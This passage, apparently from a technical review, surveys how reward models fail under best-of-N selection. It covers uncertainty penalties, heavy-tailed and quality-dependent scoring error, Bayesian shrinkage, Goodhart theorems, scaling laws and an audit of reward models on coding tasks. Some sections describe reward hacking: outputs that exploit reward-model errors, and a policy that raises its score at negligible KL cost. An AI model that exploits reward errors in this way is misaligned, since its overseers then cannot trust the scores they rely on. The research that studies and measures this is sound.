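An ensemble has to score each output several times. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, instead estimated uncertainty from a single reward model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They then fitted a normal distribution around the trained weights, narrow in directions that the training comparisons determine well and wide in the others. They used a linear approximation to convert this into a normal distribution for each output's score, with a variance Λ that tends to be larger for outputs unlike the training examples.

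This distribution is centred on the ordinary score, so ranking outputs by its mean would pick the same one as best-of-N. Only a penalty can change the choice, and Yang and colleagues tried two, subtracting either k√Λ or kΛ from the score. The method is Bayesian about the reward model's weights, but unlike the shrinkage in Smith and Winkler's recipe, it does not pull a high score towards the average quality of outputs for that prompt.

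The test resembled the one by Coste and colleagues, with 12,500 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, a proxy based on a 70-million-parameter model, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Selecting by the ordinary score led to overoptimization at large N. Both penalties reduced the damage by similar amounts, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better. A plain ensemble also did much better than the single model, and an ensemble with the Bayesian penalty did better still. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) takes the idea further by inferring a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations.

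### Penalising unusual outputs

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block took their measure of uncertainty from a technique for encouraging exploration in reinforcement learning. The technique gives a program a bonus for reaching a situation that a second network predicts badly, since bad predictions suggest that the situation is new. Yu and colleagues turned the bonus into a penalty. Their procedure has four steps.

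1. Take a trained reward model and freeze it. For each output, read off the hidden state after an early layer, the tenth in the main experiments. This list of numbers is the target.
2. Sample ordinary outputs from the language model and train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce their targets. The outputs need no labels. The training set had at most 5,000 examples, all answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark.
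3. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between the prediction and the target. A large distance suggests an unusual output.
4. Put the distances and the scores on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the distance from the score, and return the output with the highest result.

The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and an output counted as truly good if its final answer was correct. The tests used GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and the mostly non-mathematical BigBench-Hard. The predictor was not retrained for the last two. The budget N doubled from 1 up to 512. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each method's best budget and at N = 512.

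| Ranking by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty gained 9.6 percentage points at N = 512 and 3.3 points when each method used its best N. The second comparison is fairer to a developer who can tune N, and the improvement is still worthwhile. The combined method still declined slightly, losing 1.5 points between its peak and N = 512. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and matches the combined method's peak divided by the plain score's result at N = 512.

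More surprisingly, the middle row shows that on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the score and returning the most typical-looking output worked better than using the score at all. For those prompts, the score made selection among the top candidates worse, and the penalty helped mainly by outweighing it. Even on GSM8K, the penalty alone produced most of the improvement over using only the score. When Yu and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0 (score only) to 1 (penalty only), accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% to 81.0% at a weight of 0.8, then fell to 79.8%.

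Some of the gain came from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number on a line with a special marker, but the reward model often gave high scores to long explanations that left this line out. In one case it ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most outputs contain the right answer but not all follow the format, so the penalty helps by filtering out the ones that don't. A few lines of code could also filter these out, and a comparison with that filter would show how much more the penalty adds.

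The quality of the signal depended on details of the two networks. With a randomly initialised target network, as in the original exploration technique, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A more elaborate predictor matched the targets better but led to worse selections, probably because it had learned to match them on unusual outputs too. So the distance is a useful warning sign, but it does not estimate the error in the score, and subtracting it does not give a lower confidence bound with known coverage.

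### A theorem about caution

*From Curiosity to Caution* also proves that a penalty of this kind can beat best-of-N. The proof represents each output for a prompt as a list of features, y, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. True quality is a linear function of the features in a small subspace V. The score equals true quality plus a linear function of the features outside V, with coefficients u. The proof treats the two groups of features as uncorrelated, so this is the familiar model in which the score is quality plus independent normal error.

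In this model, best-of-N achieves a fixed share, 1/√(1 + v/τ²), of the quality of the best output in the pool, or 71% when the variances v and τ² are equal. The theorem therefore applies to improving on best-of-N where it already works, and does not explain why quality falls.

Let a(y) be the length of the part of y outside V, and suppose the penalty is λ·a(y), where λ is at least the length of u.

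1. The error in the score can't exceed the length of u times a(y). The penalised score is therefore never higher than true quality.
2. The chosen output has at least as high a penalised score as the truly best output in the pool. Its quality can therefore fall short of the best by no more than the gap between the best output's quality and that output's own penalised score.
3. Which output is truly best depends only on the features in V, so its other features are those of a typical draw. Its error averages zero, and the gap averages λ times the mean of a(y), whatever the value of N.

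The quality of the best output grows roughly as √(2 ln N), while the penalised rule's expected shortfall from that quality stays below a constant. As N grows, the rule therefore achieves close to 100% of the best quality, and its lead over best-of-N eventually grows in proportion to √(ln N).

With equal variances of 1, λ = 1 and a single feature outside V, the penalty exactly cancels every upward error, and the winner of 16 outputs averages at least 1.40 in quality, against 1.25 for best-of-N. If there are instead 100 such features, each with a variance of 1, and the score's error depends on only one of them, every output has a penalty of about 10, and the differences between penalties are mostly noise. The winner of 16 then averages about 1.12, which is worse than best-of-N, and the bound guarantees an advantage only at budgets too large for anyone to sample. A penalty on unusual outputs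 works best when outputs can be unusual in only a few ways and most of those ways cause errors in the reward model's score.

The theorem's setting also differs from the experiments. The theorem assumes that the predictor trains only on outputs with no features outside V, whereas the real predictor trained on samples from the same language model that wrote the candidates. It also applies to random target networks, which did poorly in the experiments. Yu and colleagues present the theorem's setting as a simplification for building intuition.

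### Confidence bounds from human comparisons

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive a lower bound with a statistical guarantee, under stronger assumptions about the reward model. Their model lets some annotators follow true quality more reliably than others and estimates this reliability from traits such as age and familiarity with language models. The score is a linear function of a fixed list of features φ, taken from an existing language model. With n comparisons, the lower bound is

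score − q · √(φᵀCφ / n),

where C is a matrix estimated from the comparisons and q comes from the normal distribution and sets the confidence level. Outputs with features that the comparisons rarely covered get a larger deduction. If the linear model is right, the expected shortfall from the best candidate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Liu and colleagues trained the model on 42,306 comparisons from a survey of 1,500 people, then selected from up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model graded the winners:

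| Budget N | Highest score | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Selecting by the lower bound beat selecting by the score at every budget, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Including 15 more tests with modified versions of best-of-N, it did better in 17 of 20, though the results have no error bars and some margins are tiny. It did almost nothing to stop overoptimization. Between N = 40 and N = 128, quality fell by 50.5 points with the score and by 50.1 with the lower bound. This is consistent with what the interval measures, which is only the uncertainty from having too few comparisons to estimate the coefficients precisely. Its accuracy depends on whether a linear function of these features can describe true quality. If it can't, the interval can be narrow and the lower bound still far from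 correct.

### Which uncertainty estimate is best?

Most of these studies test one way of estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four under the same conditions: an ensemble of small output layers on a shared language model, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian output layer. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but worse than the ensemble of output layers on one training dataset. The choice and size of the starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been fine-tuned as a reward model.

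*RewardUQ* measures accuracy and calibration on ordinary pairs of outputs, so it can miss errors among the highest-scoring outputs. It does not test selection from large pools.

### Empirical Bayes for raters

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies empirical Bayes to the people who rate outputs, rather than to the scores of candidate outputs. On a scale from 0 to 100, some raters use the whole range and others stay near the middle. For each rater, the method fits a slope and an offset that convert the reward model's score into that person's rating, then shrinks both towards the average across raters. The less precisely the data determine a rater's slope, the more the method shrinks it.

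Among 1,394 raters in the same survey that Liu and colleagues used, this reduced the typical error in predicting a held-out rating from 25.5 points, with one slope and offset for everyone, to 23.3. Fitting each rater separately without shrinkage gave 23.7. However, Raj proves that if a rater's slope is positive, the conversion keeps every list of outputs in the same order, so best-of-N returns the same winner. Accuracy on pairs of outputs was 68.34% both with and without the individual corrections. The corrections can still matter in reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

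None of these studies applies empirical-Bayes shrinkage directly to the candidates in best-of-N. A developer could try it by using a sample of outputs of known quality to estimate how scoring error grows with one of these uncertainty signals. Ranking the same pools by raw score, posterior mean and lower confidence bound would then show how much of the gain from an uncertainty penalty comes from shrinkage, and whether the lower bound's additional penalty improves selection further.

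## When are the very highest scores a worse bet than those just below them?

If a reward model's large errors are fairly common, an extreme score is mostly a sign of an extreme error, and an output with a lower score can be more likely to be good. If errors become rare quickly enough as they get larger, the highest-scoring outputs are still the best bet.

### One example with three kinds of error

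Suppose every output is either good (quality 1) or bad (quality 0), with even odds, and the score adds an independent error with density p. To score s, a good output needs an error of s − 1 and a bad output needs an error of s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output with score s is good are therefore

p(s − 1) / p(s).

At high scores, the probability that an output is good depends on how much rarer the larger of these two errors is. The table gives this probability for three error densities: the normal, proportional to e^(−x²/2); the Laplace, proportional to e^(−|x|); and the Cauchy, proportional to 1/(1 + x²). The Cauchy is the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, and its tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

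| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 20 | nearly 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Under normal error, the odds that an output with score s is good rather than bad are e^(s − 1/2), so each extra point multiplies them by 2.7. A score of 20 requires an error of 20 if the output is bad and 19 if it is good, and the larger error is about 300 million times rarer. Under Laplace error, each additional unit of error is always 2.7 times rarer, so every score of 1 or more gives the same odds. Under Cauchy error, an error of 20 is only about 10% rarer than an error of 19, so a score of 20 is hardly any evidence of quality.

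The Cauchy odds that an output with score s is good are (1 + s²)/(1 + (s − 1)²). They peak where s² − s − 1 = 0, at a score of about 1.62, where the probability is 0.72. At higher scores, the probability falls back towards 0.5, the chance that a random output is good. The peak is exactly at the 75th percentile in this example, so the calibration curve falls across the top quarter of the ranks.

Putting the three calibration curves into the formula for V(N) gives the chance that best-of-N returns a good output:

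| Budget N | Normal error | Laplace error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Gui and colleagues calculated the best budgets for Student-t errors, again with quality 0 or 1 and even odds. The best budget was 5 with one degree of freedom (Cauchy error), 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these budgets but lowered the peak quality.

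### Shrinkage that reverses the order

Under Cauchy error, correct shrinkage changes the choice even though all the scores are equally reliable. Two scores s and s′ above 0.5 have the same posterior mean when (s − 0.5)(s′ − 0.5) = 1.25. For example, a score of 3 has the same posterior mean as a score of 1, and a score of 20 has the same posterior mean as a score of 0.56. Among outputs that scored 0.7, 2 and 20, the one that scored 2 has the highest posterior mean and the one that scored 20 has the lowest.

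Under heavy-tailed error, the most extreme scores have lower posterior means than moderate ones, so discarding the top scores approximates correct shrinkage. With 16 outputs, the highest scorer is good 58% of the time, the second highest 64% and the fourth highest 69%. Choosing the output with the highest posterior mean gives a good one 72% of the time, which is almost the highest probability for any single score in this example. A developer who always discarded the top three and chose the fourth would get most of that gain without calculating a posterior.

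The rule depends on the assumed error distribution, though. Under normal error, taking the fourth-highest score would lower the chance of a good output from 86% to about 70%. Even under Cauchy error, a fixed rule sometimes discards the wrong outputs, because the highest of 16 scores may be only 1.8. Selecting by posterior mean takes the actual scores into account and would usually keep that output.

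### Outlier rejection in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians worked out this behaviour long before reward models existed. Dawid showed in 1973 that an observation with heavy-tailed error can lose its influence on the posterior as it moves ever further from the prior. O'Hagan studied outlier rejection in 1979, and Hamura (2023), in *A Simple Proof of Posterior Robustness*, gives a short modern treatment. If the error model has suitable tails, Bayes' rule removes the influence of outliers without anyone having to identify them.

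If quality and error are both standard normal, a score of 15 shrinks to an estimated quality of 7.5, which implies an error of 7.5 as well, and both values are almost impossibly high. Desgagné (2015), in *Robustness to Outliers in Location–Scale Parameter Model Using Log-Regularly Varying Distributions*, calls this kind of compromise undesirable because neither the prior nor the observation supports it. With heavy tails, the posterior instead returns to the prior if the error has the heavier tail, and follows the score if true quality does, much as the method used at Meta hardly shrinks very large effects.

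Desgagné also distinguishes partial from whole rejection. If the observations are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, plus four more that all move towards infinity, a Laplace model estimates the centre by the median, which settles at 50. The four outliers don't pull the estimate to infinity, but they still raise it to the largest of the ordinary observations. A model that rejects them wholly gives about 30. The Laplace and Cauchy columns in the first table show the same difference. An extreme score has a fixed influence under Laplace error, while under Cauchy error its influence grows at first and then falls towards zero as the score becomes more extreme.

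Rejecting outliers completely is harder when the typical size of the errors is also unknown. Hamura explains that the error density must then fall roughly as 1/|x|, apart from logarithmic factors, which is slower than any Student-t density. The ordinary observations must also outnumber the outliers. A developer who fits a Student-t error model and estimates its scale from the same scores may therefore get only partial rejection. The theory covers simple models best, and O'Hagan and Pericchi write in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* that its results do not begin to address models as complex as those in routine use.

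### A theorem for bounded quality

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of the three-way split in the example. They assume that true quality R lies between a worst value and a best value and that the error is independent of it. For an error density p, let

ψ(t) = −d/dt log p(t)

be the rate at which the log density falls at an error of size t, and let λ be the value that ψ(t) approaches as t grows. As the score increases, the posterior mean then approaches

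E[R·e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)].

For a given extreme score, if the output's quality is one unit higher, the error must be one unit smaller. Far out in the tail, that smaller error is about e^λ times more likely, so the prior weight of each quality r is multiplied by e^(λr).

- If λ is infinite, as for normal error, only the best possible quality keeps any weight, and the posterior mean rises to that value.
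- If λ is positive and finite, as for Laplace or logistic error, the posterior mean approaches a level between the average quality and the best. In the example λ is 1 and the level is e/(1 + e), or 0.73.
- If λ is zero, as for Student-t, Pareto or log-normal error, all the weights are equal and the posterior mean returns to the average quality of all outputs.

In the last case, V(N) returns to the quality of a random output as N grows, so if any N does better than a random choice, some finite N is best.

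They also show that log-concavity, which earlier guaranteed that the posterior mean never falls as the score rises, is necessary for that guarantee. For any error density that isn't log-concave, there are two quality levels for which the posterior mean falls somewhere as the score rises.

The share of scores with heavy-tailed error does not affect the limit, only how high scores must be before that error matters. In the earlier example of good and bad outputs, suppose that 99% of scores have normal error and a random 1% have Cauchy error. The probability that an output is good rises to 0.94 at a score of 3.7, as expected with normal error. It then drops to 0.72 at a score of 5 and 0.59 at a score of 6, because nearly all scores that high come from the 1% with Cauchy error. Only about 0.3% of outputs score above 3.7, so a developer who samples 16 at a time would rarely see one.

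### Unbounded quality

Assuming an upper limit on quality suits answers that are either right or wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) allows quality to have no upper limit. It models selection as accepting any output that scores at least t, then raising t, and proves two results for error that is independent of quality.

The first concerns subexponential errors, a slightly narrower class than heavy-tailed ones. When two such errors add up to something very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of the total. If the error is subexponential and its tail is heavier than that of quality by a little more than a factor of t, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to the average for all outputs, so selection no longer improves average quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

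The second result applies when the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does. The average quality of accepted outputs then grows without limit as t rises, for any distribution of quality with a finite mean and no upper bound. This extends an earlier argument by Gao and colleagues, in which both error and quality were normally distributed.

When quality and error are both normally distributed, a high score, which is their sum, most likely comes from a moderately large amount of each, because very large values of either are so rare. With heavy tails, one extreme value is more likely than two large ones, so nearly all of a high score comes from a single source. If error has the heavier tail, that source is usually error.

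Kwa and colleagues also examine reinforcement learning, where developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original distribution of outputs, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a model can raise its average score by any amount while keeping the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a fraction 1/t² of outputs score above t, for every t above 1. At t = 1,000, that is one output in a million. Raising that fraction to one in a thousand adds about 2 to the average score, at a divergence of about 0.006. At t = 1,000,000, raising the fraction from one in a trillion to one in a million also adds about 2, at a divergence of about 0.00001. The average quality barely changes, since almost all outputs are the same as before. Training may not find such a solution, but the penalty would do little to prevent it.

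A real reward model accepts inputs of limited length, so it can give only finitely many scores and cannot have an infinite tail. In practice, a heavy-tailed distribution only needs to describe the model's errors well over the range that a search can reach.

### Tests on simulated pools

Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 512 outputs, using 20,000 pools for each setting. In the main tests they drew quality uniformly from −1.73 to 1.73, which gives a standard deviation of 1, and scaled the errors so that the correlation between score and quality ranged from 0.5 to 0.95.

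Quality kept rising with N under normal error and levelled off under Laplace error. Under Student-t error with ν = 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, quality fell in all 24 settings. The results were borderline for ν = 10, and quality was still rising at N = 512 for ν = 30. The theorem also applies in these two cases, but N must be larger for the decline to show clearly. For large N, the advantage over a random choice shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), which at N = 512 is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30.

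A more accurate score delayed the fall and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the loss between that peak and N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at N = 128 and the loss was only 0.02. A team with a good reward model and a modest N could therefore have heavy-tailed errors without noticing.

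The decline appeared in 17 of 54 settings when quality was normally distributed, compared with 24 of 54 when it was uniform and 28 of 54 when it was either 0 or 1. A normal distribution is unbounded, so an output can reach the top ranks through exceptional quality as well as through an exceptional error in its score.

### When bad outputs have noisier scores

If a reward model's error is independent of an output's true quality, best-of-N can waste computation but can't do worse on average than choosing at random. Higher quality raises an output's score by the same amount whatever the error, so it can only improve the output's chance of being selected.

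This guarantee disappears if the size of the error depends on quality, and heavy tails are not needed. Suppose that outputs of quality r have normal errors with standard deviation σ(r). Apart from a constant, the log density of a score s among them is

−(s − r)²/(2σ(r)²) − log σ(r).

Expanding the square gives a term −s²/(2σ(r)²) and a term s·r/σ(r)². When s is large, the first term dominates, and it depends on quality only through σ(r). An extreme score therefore most likely comes from the quality level with the noisiest scores. Gui and colleagues call this "scale beats shift" and prove that if one quality level has the largest σ, best-of-N converges to that level as N grows, even if that level is the worst.

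The example shows this if the standard deviation of the scores stays at 1 for good outputs but rises to 1.4 for bad ones. The average scores are still 1 and 0.

| Score | Probability that the output is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.05 |

With this error, a score of 6 is strong evidence of low quality, whereas under Cauchy error a score of 20 was weak evidence of high quality. Correct shrinkage would rank every output that scores above 3.9 below an unscored one, so the case for discarding the highest scores is much stronger here.

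In the simulations of this kind by Gui and colleagues, the error's standard deviation was about 7.4 times as large for the worst outputs as for the best. In the four settings where the correlation between score and quality ranged from 0.5 to 0.8, quality peaked at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32 and then fell. At a correlation of 0.5, it fell by 1.94 from its peak. Because the average quality was 0 and the highest possible was 1.73, a fall that large left best-of-N worse than a random choice. At a correlation of 0.8, quality fell by 0.60, even though the score ordered 83% of pairs correctly. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality did not decline up to N = 512.

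When the pattern was reversed so that the best outputs got the noisiest scores, quality was highest at N = 512 in all six settings. Noise does no harm among the highest scores if the outputs it lifts there are mostly good.

### A contest between two tails

For tasks with right and wrong answers, best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses how this comparison changes with N. For small N, the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers usually score higher, but for large N it depends on which of the two has the heavier upper tail. Four patterns are possible.

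| | Correct answers have the heavier tail | Incorrect answers have the heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one | Accuracy rises towards 1 | Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0 |
| An incorrect answer usually outscores a correct one | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 1 | Accuracy falls towards 0 |

If correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed scores, then for large enough N the highest score almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation. The means decide only if the standard deviations are equal. The share of correct answers among the outputs doesn't change the accuracy that best-of-N approaches as N grows. Yano and colleagues simulated all four patterns with normal scores and between 5% and 50% of answers correct, and the accuracy curves had the predicted shapes.

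Overoptimization is the top right pattern. Yano and colleagues estimate when it sets in by approximating the largest of n normal scores as μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Write c for correct and w for incorrect answers. The two maxima are equal when

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n),

and solving for n gives

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

In the example the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, so n* = exp(3.125), or about 23. The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. If the standard deviations differed by 0.3, n* would be about 260, and if they differed by 0.2, about 270,000.

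Yano and colleagues point out that n* is a rough crossing point, not the exact best budget. In the example, accuracy peaks at 67% with seven or eight outputs, then falls to 65% at N = 23, 59% at N = 64, 49% at N = 256 and 38% at N = 1,000. The formula overestimates the best N by a factor of about three. The posterior mean is highest at a score of 2.04, and 11% of outputs score above that. Accuracy starts to fall once the pool is likely to include one of them.

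The formula also errs in the other direction, by putting the crossing itself at too small an n. The maxima become equal when each is 2.5 standard deviations above its mean, and √(2 ln n) reaches 2.5 at n = 23. But the largest of 23 normal draws averages 1.93 standard deviations above the mean, and it takes about 100 draws to average 2.5. If half the answers are correct, getting 100 of each kind takes a pool of about 200. A stopping rule built on n* therefore needs testing at the budgets where a developer would use it.

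Even when best-of-N works, competition between correct and incorrect answers for the top score slows its improvement. With a perfect selector, the chance of failure falls exponentially in N, because one correct answer in the pool is enough. Yano and colleagues find that when scores are normally distributed and correct answers have the heavier tail, it falls only as a power of N, because each new correct answer must also outscore a growing number of incorrect ones.

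### Is independent error the wrong model?

The theorems of Kwa and colleagues about selecting high scores assume that the error in a score is independent of the output's true quality, and they acknowledge that this assumption seems to fail in practice. There are good reasons to expect it to fail. An ambitious answer may have more chance of being excellent and also be harder to grade, and an answer written to persuade may earn a high score because it hides its faults. In both cases, the error depends on the output. If such errors cause most failures, models with independent heavy-tailed error describe a real danger but not the main one.

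Some evidence supports the objection. Gui and colleagues found that some real reward models made best-of-N worse than a random choice on programming problems. Independent error cannot cause this, however heavy its tail. Yano and colleagues also measured real scores and often found a larger variance among incorrect answers than among correct ones.

If the objection is right, the overall distribution of scores doesn't reliably show whether the top scores can be trusted. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, all errors are normally distributed and the pooled scores have light tails, yet accuracy falls towards zero as N grows. The pooled scores can also have a heavy tail made up almost entirely of correct answers, in which case best-of-N keeps improving.

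Weakening the independence assumption is difficult in theory. Kwa and colleagues note that conditions which seem sufficient for a good outcome often turn out not to be. For right-or-wrong tasks, though, shrinkage doesn't need the assumption. Whatever the errors look like, the odds that an output with score s is correct are

(prior odds) × p_c(s)/p_w(s),

where p_c and p_w are the densities of the scores of correct and incorrect answers. A developer with enough checked answers can estimate this ratio directly. If it falls at the top, the correctly shrunken scores fall there too. The difficulty is that the estimate depends on the highest-scoring answers, and an ordinary sample contains very few of them.

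## How often do real reward models fail at the top, and how can one tell?

In the experiments that first measured overoptimization, true quality rose and then fell as the number of samples increased. A later audit tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task and found failures only in programming, where nearly half of the models failed. Detecting these failures requires outputs of known quality, because they aren't visible in the scores alone.

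### The first curves

Gao and colleagues had a reward model with 6 billion parameters label 90,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on them, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The 6-billion-parameter model also supplied the true quality. For best-of-N, the gain in true quality over an average output closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the winners and the language model's ordinary outputs. For best-of-N, this divergence depends only on the budget. The winner's quantile u has density N·u^(N−1), compared with 1 for an ordinary output, so the divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) over winners. The average of ln u is −1/N, which gives

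KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

That is about 1.8 at N = 16, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where the slope a − 2b·d is zero and the gain is a²/(4b). It falls back to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL. The gain changes slowly with N. If it peaks at N = 100, best-of-10 gets 86% of the peak gain, best-of-1,000 gets 92% and best-of-10,000 gets 74%. The selected output would be no better than a random one only at about 5 million candidates. The earlier hypothetical blind spot in the top 1% of ranks did far more damage by N = 256.

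Gao and colleagues chose the formula using budgets of up to 1,000 outputs, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count, and b was smaller for larger models. Halving b alone would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL at which it occurs. In the example, that would move the peak from 100 outputs to about 5 million.

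More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many fresh comparisons helped substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times did not help. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons do about equally well in best-of-N, regardless of their size and amount of training data. A larger language model gained less from best-of-N selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller model's.

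Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and looked for the missing scaling law for the amount of training data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons used for training, and its scores were treated as the true quality. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), and tested each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 outputs per prompt. The gain at the best budget grew roughly as √(ln M).

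Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain,

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. There are two separate limits here. A selector that stays within divergence K can't gain more than σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for the prompt at hand, so the data can't help find anything better than the best of those. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only about a quarter.

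For the smallest reward model with clean labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, ln M explained 99.0%, and M itself only 57.1%. The diminishing returns are therefore clear, but the exact formula is less certain, although √(ln M) did predict significantly better than ln M for the two larger reward models with clean labels. The explanation is less well supported than the fit, because the theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a real reward model is useful because it generalises to new responses.

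### Are the tails of real scores heavy?

Heavy-tailed error could explain these declines. Kwa and colleagues looked for it in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and the scores of the written texts looked roughly normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed, but that result is less relevant because best-of-N is used on text written by a model.

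Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and Llama would almost never write it. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 from the base model. Best-of-N would need about 1.7 million outputs to move that far. This is a small gain for a large divergence, whereas the danger with heavy-tailed rewards is that a tiny divergence can raise the average score a lot.

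Light-tailed scores don't explain why quality fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because error and quality are dependent, so that outputs that exploit a reward model's mistakes also tend to be bad. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't. They can't tell which explanation is right because they measured scores, not errors, and measuring errors requires knowing which outputs are good.

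### An audit with checked answers

Gui and colleagues ran such an audit on PPE, a public collection released in 2024. It has about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+), and instructions that software can check (IFEval). Four language models wrote the outputs, 32 for each prompt. Thirteen learned reward models scored them, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

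The procedure needs only the scores and a correct-or-incorrect label for each output.

1. Rank the K outputs for each prompt by score. If several outputs tie, give each of them the average correctness of the tied group.
2. Average correctness over prompts at each rank. The result, c₁ for the lowest rank up to c_K for the highest, is a direct estimate of the calibration curve.
3. Compute the value of best-of-N for every N up to K. If N outputs come at random from the pool, the winner has rank j when one of them is the output at rank j and the other N − 1 come from the j − 1 outputs below it. The expected correctness is therefore the sum over j of c_j · C(j−1, N−1)/C(K, N), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.
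4. Calculate the tail excess, which here is the average correctness of the top four outputs minus the average for all 32. If it is negative, the highest-scoring outputs are worse than a random one.
5. Choose a budget on half of the prompts, test it on the other half, then swap the halves.

The last step guards against the winner's curse in the choice of budget.

### Failures only in code

Tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task. All six were on MBPP+, the coding task, where six of the 13 reward models failed. None failed on the other four tasks, so an overall failure rate of 9% would be misleading.

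| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ordered correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Correctness lost by N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

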